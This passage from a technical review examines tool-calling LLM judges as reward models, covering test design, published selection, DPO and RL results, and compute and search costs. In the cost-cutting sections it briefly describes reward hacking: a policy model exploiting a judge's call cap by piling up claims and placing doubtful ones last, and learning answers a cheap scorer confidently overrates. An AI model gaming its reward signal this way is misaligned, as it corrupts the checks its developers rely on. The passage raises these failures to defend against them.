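|---|---|---|
| Familiar task: math problems | long calculations | trip lengths that depend on real departure times |
| New task: travel plans | plans that must stay within a budget | plans that rely on a particular connection |

The pairs that don't need the tool should look similar to the pairs that do. For instance, two plans might both mention trains, but one schedules a museum visit on a day when, according to the prompt, the museum is closed. Without such pairs, a judge that calls the timetable whenever the word "train" appears could seem to have learned when the tool is needed.

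Each judge would take the test three times, with the tool disabled, optional and required. Shi and colleagues already compare judges with and without tools in AJ-Bench. The prompt should stay the same all three times, as it does when *ToolVision* measures whether a model needs a tool. The untrained base model should take the same test, since it may already be able to use a new tool from the tool's description.

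The runs with the tool disabled and required show where it helps. If Δ is the gain in accuracy from requiring a call, the quality of the judge's timing is the difference between two call rates:

$$D = P(\text{call} \mid \Delta > 0) - P(\text{call} \mid \Delta \le 0)$$

A judge that calls a tool only when it helps has a D of 1, and one that always calls, never calls or calls at random has a D of 0. For *SCRIBE*'s web search, D would be roughly 0.33 − 0.13 = 0.20, assuming one search per question and no need for the web on the older questions. It's again best to estimate Δ over groups of similar pairs.

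Accuracy can't replace these counts. Suppose 100 pairs need the timetable and 100 don't. Without the timetable, a judge gets 50 of the first group right by guessing and 90 of the second by reading. With it, the judge gets 95 of the first group right, and the calls don't lower its accuracy on the second.

| Invented judge | Calls on 100 pairs that need it | Calls on 100 that don't | Accuracy | D |
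|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool disabled | 0 | 0 | 70.0% | – |
| Calls at random | 30 | 30 | 76.8% | 0 |
| Always calls | 100 | 100 | 92.5% | 0 |
| Usually calls when needed | 90 | 10 | 90.3% | 0.80 |

The judge that calls at random gains almost seven points from a new tool, and a paper could easily report that gain as successful transfer. The judge that always calls is the most accurate. A developer might well prefer it if the timetable is free and reliable, but its 100 needless calls would become a problem with a slow or misleading tool.

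Each claim then has its own result to look for:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts stay accurate on new tasks | the trained judge beats its base model on travel plans, with the same tool access | its lead exists only on math |
| Known tools are still well timed | D for Python is about as high on travel plans as on math | D falls toward 0, even if accuracy holds up |
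| The judge can use a new tool | an optional timetable raises accuracy on the pairs that need it, by more than it does for the base model | even a required call doesn't help |

If the timetable helps only when the judge is required to call it, the judge can operate the tool but doesn't recognize when to use it. If even a required call doesn't help, it would be worth testing the judge on Python with a different name and call format. If the judge fails that test, it has probably learned a particular way of writing calls, and the developer can learn little from its failure with the timetable about how well it judges when to use a tool.

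With 250 pairs of each kind in each part, the standard error of each accuracy or call rate would be at most 3.2 percentage points. The trained judge and its base model would make 12,000 judgments in total, about 6% of the number of trajectories that TIR-Judge samples in one pass over its training data.

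## Benefits and costs inside policy training

A tool-calling judge is worth its cost only if it improves a policy model's answers. You et al. warn that high scores on fixed pairs of answers may not predict this improvement, so developers also need to test how well judges select answers and train models.

Best-of-N is the easiest of these tests because the judge only picks among existing answers, and the policy model can't adapt to the judge's mistakes. In DPO, the policy model learns from one set of verdicts. Online reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy model keeps writing new answers for the judge to score, which gives it many chances to find ones the judge overrates. Online training also has fewer results than selection and depends more on the judge's speed.

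### Choosing among finished answers

Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to pick among answers written by several policy models and compared it with RRM-7B, a text-only reasoning judge. For the two AIME competitions, each policy model wrote 16 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, combined across policy models. The TIR-Judge results are for the 8B Zero version, comparing answers in pairs.

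| Benchmark | Policy models | Single attempt | Majority vote | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4 | 45.8 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 4 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 3 | 32.3 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 87.0 |

TIR-Judge's lead over RRM ranges from 3.9 points on BigCodeBench to 6.7 on AIME 2024. Across both years of AIME, the lead is only 14 problems out of 240, all from the two weaker policy models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The judges tied in both years with the two stronger models. The BigCodeBench lead is more reliable because it amounts to 134 problems out of 3,417 and appears with every policy model.

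IFEval is probably the benchmark best suited to Python, since a script can check whether a response follows its instructions. RRM did no better than a majority vote on IFEval, but it was also trained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to Python alone.

Listwise judging needs fewer judgments than a pairwise knockout, but it was less accurate on code. The same 8B judge solved 1,362 BigCodeBench problems with listwise judging and 1,462 with the pairwise knockout, compared with 1,328 for RRM. Switching to listwise judging therefore removed about three-quarters of the judge's lead over RRM.

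Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on 32 answers per prompt from Llama3-8B and from GPT-4o. The prompts came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from IFEval and CELLO, which test instruction following. RewardAgent chose better answers than ArmoRM, its base reward model, and did better still when the researchers bypassed the router and picked the checker themselves. They report these results only in charts, so exact gains are hard to give. RewardAgent's advantage over ArmoRM held for GPT-4o's answers even though RewardAgent ran on the weaker GPT-4o mini.

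### Training on the judge's labels

Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to label pairs for DPO. The policy model was a 7B Zephyr model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. One set of answers came from UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt from various models. The policy model wrote the other set, with eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. In both sets, the highest-scoring answer for each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The last column averages the four tests shown and two general knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

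| Labels from | Answers from | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 50.5 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 50.8 |
| RewardAgent | UltraFeedback | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 51.4 |
| ArmoRM | policy model | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 49.3 |
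| RewardAgent | policy model | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 53.1 |

RewardAgent's labels were barely better than ArmoRM's when the answers came from UltraFeedback, but when the answers came from the policy model itself, they were better on every test, by 3.8 points on average. One possible reason is that answers from a single model are similar in style, so factual errors and failures to follow instructions matter more to the ranking.

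On TriviaQA, training on ArmoRM's labels made the policy model worse at factual questions, while training on RewardAgent's labels kept it about where it started. RewardAgent takes its facts from the language model's memory by default, so this result wasn't necessarily due to a tool. The gains on IFEval and CELLO are more likely to come from RewardAgent's Python checks.

RewardAgent's labels consistently beat GPT-4's original ones on the policy model's own answers, but on UltraFeedback's answers GPT-4's labels did better on CELLO and on MT-Bench, a chat test. Peng and colleagues write that RewardAgent's labels were consistently better, without making this exception.

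In a similar experiment, Hu and colleagues used OpenRM, the judge that searches Wikipedia and arXiv, to label UltraFeedback pairs, then trained Qwen-2.5 models on those pairs with DPO.

| Policy model | Labels from | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No DPO | 32.19 | 38.17 | 42.33 | 37.56 |
| 3B | RM-R1 | 32.07 | 38.23 | 43.69 | 37.99 |
| 3B | OpenRM | 34.03 | 38.60 | 44.56 | 39.03 |
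| 7B | No DPO | 39.04 | 48.55 | 50.19 | 45.93 |
| 7B | RM-R1 | 41.00 | 48.81 | 51.53 | 47.11 |
| 7B | OpenRM | 43.33 | 50.63 | 50.12 | 48.03 |

OpenRM's labels raised the 7B model's average by 2.10 points, while labels from RM-R1, which reads text only, raised it by 1.18. The 7B model didn't improve on TriviaQA with OpenRM's labels, which is odd because OpenRM is built to look up facts. Hu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with OpenRM's search switched off, so the value of searching remains unclear.

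In DPO, the judge finishes labeling before training starts, so a slow search or a crashed script delays the labels but doesn't leave the policy model's GPUs idle. The developer can also retry failed calls.

### Scoring answers during reinforcement learning

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested Themis in online training. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on TARA, then trained it further with PPO, using rewards from either Themis or an ordinary scalar model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning lowered it from 11.19 to 8.14, and PPO lowered it further, to 8.10 with the scalar model and 7.88 with Themis. Each token was therefore about 2.8% more probable on average with Themis than with the scalar model. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because a model can predict text slightly better and still make arithmetic errors.

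The human comparison is more informative. People compared the two PPO-trained models' answers to 200 prompts in four areas and preferred the Themis-trained model in all four, with large gains on factual questions and arithmetic. Li and colleagues give its average advantage as 32%, but call it both a win rate and "+32%". If the figure is wins minus losses, the model won on 64 more prompts than it lost. If it is the share of wins, the size of the lead depends on how many comparisons were ties. The training also used TARA, whose questions suit Themis's tools unusually well.

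*SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a judge for computer-use agents, provides a better-controlled comparison. It trained agents with GRPO in three domains, starting from two base models, and changed only the reward. Agents trained on SeekJudge's verdicts had a success rate on the test tasks 3.3 points higher than agents trained on the built-in rule-based reward. The rule-based reward produced the highest success rate on the training tasks, where it was also used to measure success.

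The SeekJudge team also repeated some runs to measure the noise, and found a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The gap between two single runs therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and averaging over six settings reduces it to 1.15:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.0^2}{6}} \approx 1.15$$

The 3.3-point gain is 2.9 times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. But when a developer compares two rewards with one run each, a gain of two or three points could be chance. Several of the DPO gains are no larger than this, although DPO may vary less between runs.

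SeekJudge's lead reflects the whole judge, including a reward finer-grained than pass or fail, so it doesn't isolate the value of gathering evidence. None of these online comparisons tests the same judge with and without its tools during policy training. Xu and colleagues left policy training with TIR-Judge to future work, and Zhang and colleagues tested AgentV-RL only on choosing and revising solutions.

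### What a judgment costs

Zhang and colleagues timed AgentV-RL on one A100 GPU, with 128 solutions in each batch. These are averages per solution.

| Judge | Tokens | Rounds | Python calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, text only | 2,560 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 119.0 |
| Forward check only | 4,114 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 159.1 |
| Backward check only | 4,235 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 164.3 |
| Full AgentV-RL | 8,349 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 323.4 |

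The full judge takes 2.7 times as long as its base model. Python seems to account for little of this, since the judge averages 11.3 rounds but only 1.6 Python calls, and spends most rounds planning or checking a step in words. The full judge's time is the sum of its two checks, so running them side by side on two GPUs should cut the wait to about 164 seconds, though not the total computation. A single check takes only about a third longer than the base model.

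A judge that uses more tokens per answer can also make up for having fewer answers to choose from. On MATH500, AgentV-RL picked a correct solution for 73.8% of problems when choosing from 32 candidates. With the base model as the judge, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with 64 candidates and was no higher with 128. Judging 32 solutions with AgentV-RL takes about 267,000 tokens, while judging 128 with the base model takes about 328,000 and requires the policy model to generate 96 more solutions.

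Xu and colleagues, by contrast, report that Python added no inference time to TIR-Judge. Both results can be true. A judge's time is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{n}{v} + k\,d$$

where n is the number of tokens it writes, v is its writing speed, k is the number of calls and d is the wait for each. A call adds to the second term but can shrink the first. Suppose counting letters by eye takes 800 tokens and a script takes 150. At 50 tokens per second, the judge needs 16 seconds without Python. With Python it needs 3 seconds to write the script and perhaps half a second to run it.

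TIR-Judge's training also favored short trajectories, while AgentV-RL goes through its full checking procedure twice for every solution. The baselines differ too, since Zhang and colleagues compared AgentV-RL with its own base model, and Xu and colleagues compared TIR-Judge with judges that other teams had trained to reason at length. Calling a tool can therefore add very little overhead, while a long checking procedure adds noticeably more.

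### One training step

AgentV-RL's timings make it possible to estimate the cost of judging during online training. Suppose each step has 128 prompts with eight answers each, for a total of 1,024 answers. That makes eight batches of 128:

$$8 \times 323.4\ \text{s} \approx 43\ \text{minutes}, \qquad 8 \times 119.0\ \text{s} \approx 16\ \text{minutes}$$

The first figure is for AgentV-RL and the second for its base model. The estimate assumes that one A100 judges every answer once, that the batches run one after another, that each batch takes the average time in the table, and that the answers are about as long as the math solutions in the test. It excludes the time the policy model needs to write the answers and learn from them. With eight GPUs, the judging would take about 5.4 minutes with AgentV-RL and 2 minutes with the base model.

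Judging 500 training steps would take about 360 GPU-hours with AgentV-RL and about 130 with its base model. Xu and colleagues' cost figures imply roughly $3 an hour for an H100, a faster GPU. At that price, judging would cost about $1,070 with AgentV-RL and $390 with the base model. Running a judge in one long training run can therefore cost more than the $340 to $690 that Xu and colleagues estimate for training an 8B judge.

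The format of the verdict also affects how many judgments are needed. GRPO needs a score for every answer in each group of eight. Scoring answers one at a time takes 1,024 judgments, while comparing every pair within each group would take 3,584. A knockout would take only 896, but it identifies the best answer in each group without ranking the other seven.

Search adds both cost and time. If the judge makes two searches per answer, each step needs 2,048 queries, and 500 steps need about a million. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand queries, search adds about $1,000. If the search service accepts ten queries a second, the queries alone take more than three minutes per step.

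Slow calls are another problem, because an ordinary training step can't finish until the last verdict arrives. In AgentV-RL, fewer than 0.1% of Python calls timed out. At a rate of 0.1%, about 19% of batches and 81% of full steps (about 1,640 calls each) would contain a timeout. A ten-second limit keeps the resulting delay small, but calls to a web page or a live desktop are slower and fail more often, so a few trajectories could delay all the others.

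Even judges without tools can be expensive at this scale. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, estimates that a typical run needs 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 as the judge. These calls cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. The judge reads screenshots and the agent's record. If the price rose in proportion to AgentV-RL's extra tokens, judging the same run would cost about $1,800.

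### Cutting the cost

*Agent World Model* (2026) describes training tool-using agents with a simple program that checks the format of every tool call. A malformed call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1, and only attempts that end normally go to the judge, a language model supported by code. Ending an attempt early saves the computation needed to finish and judge it. But a format rule that is too strict would end attempts that could have succeeded.

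RewardAgent saves searches by looking up only the claims on which two answers differ. If each answer makes 20 claims and they disagree on three, it needs three lookups instead of 40. The proportional saving is smaller for GRPO because a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. At three disputed claims per pair, that is 84 lookups, compared with 160 for checking every claim. Looking up each disputed claim only once across the group would reduce the number further.

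This method misses errors that the answers share. This problem grows during training because the policy model's answers tend to become more alike. Checking a few shared claims at random would catch some of these errors.

TIR-Judge and AgentV-RL both allow at most three tool calls, which limits the worst-case running time. But a cap on calls does little to reduce the average time for a judge like AgentV-RL, which spends most of its time generating text, so a limit on tokens or total time would save more. Any cap also leaves some answers only partly checked. A policy model could learn to write answers with more claims than the judge has calls to check, and put the doubtful ones last. Checking claims in random order would make that harder.

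The eight answers to a prompt often raise the same question, so a judge may send the same search eight times. Caching the first result and reusing it could avoid up to seven of those queries. Caching helps less with Python, since each script usually contains a different answer, and it is unsafe for live software, where the stored result may be out of date. It also repeats errors. If a search engine returns a bad page one time in ten, separate searches mislead the judge about roughly one answer in ten, but a cached bad page misleads it about every answer in the group, and in later steps too if the cache persists. Stored results should expire, and the judge should occasionally repeat a search.

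OpenRM searches a local copy of Wikipedia, so it needs no paid search service, and the same query returns the same pages throughout training. This makes runs easier to reproduce, but the facts in the copy go out of date. Updating the index between runs would fix most outdated facts, though it would make those runs harder to compare. Retrieval also adds delay, which Hu and colleagues list among OpenRM's limitations.

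Asynchronous scoring lets the policy model write new answers while the judge scores earlier ones. If writing takes 20 minutes and judging takes 43, each step takes 43 minutes instead of 63. The total computation stays the same, and the judge remains the bottleneck until it gets more GPUs.

The drawback is that the verdicts arrive after the policy model has changed. PPO and GRPO can correct for small changes, but an answer from many updates ago is a poor guide to what the current model should do. A system that trains on whichever verdicts arrive first will also use mostly answers that are quick to check, so long answers and answers that need a search will be underrepresented. Waiting for every answer in a group, with a limit on how old the group may be, avoids most of these problems.

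You and colleagues recommend matching the effort to the case, with a light check when that is enough and more tools or human review when the evidence is weak. VAGEN's prompt already does this within a single judgment by reading the agent's record before touching the software. In policy training, a cheap scorer could judge every answer and send only uncertain ones to the tool-calling judge. If the scorer takes time c per batch, the full judge takes time C, and a share f of the answers goes on to the full judge, the average time is

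$$T = c + f\,C$$

If AgentV-RL's base model scores the answers and a quarter of them are escalated to the full judge, judging 1,024 answers takes about 27 minutes instead of 43. If more than 63% are escalated, the process takes longer than sending every answer straight to the full judge. A scalar reward model writes no reasoning, so it would be much faster and could save time even if most answers still went to the full judge.

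This arrangement depends on the scorer having low confidence when its scores are wrong. A policy model gains most from answers that the scorer confidently overrates, because the full judge never checks them. Training would make such answers more common, and the share of escalated answers might fall, which would look like progress. Sending a random 5% of the confident cases to the full judge would add about two minutes per step in this example and show whether the scorer and the judge were disagreeing more as training went on.

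A developer can also use the expensive judge to train a cheaper one. OpenWebRL trained an 8B judge on GPT-4.1's explanations and verdicts for 12,500 attempts. At 1.3 cents each, those labels would cost about $158, less than a third of the price of judging a single run with GPT-4.1, and the new judge can be used for many runs. The same method could train a text-only judge on a tool-calling judge's verdicts. The text-only judge might learn which errors are common, but it couldn't look up a new fact or run a new program. Its training data would also come from an earlier policy model's answers, so it would need new labels from the tool-calling judge as the policy model changed.
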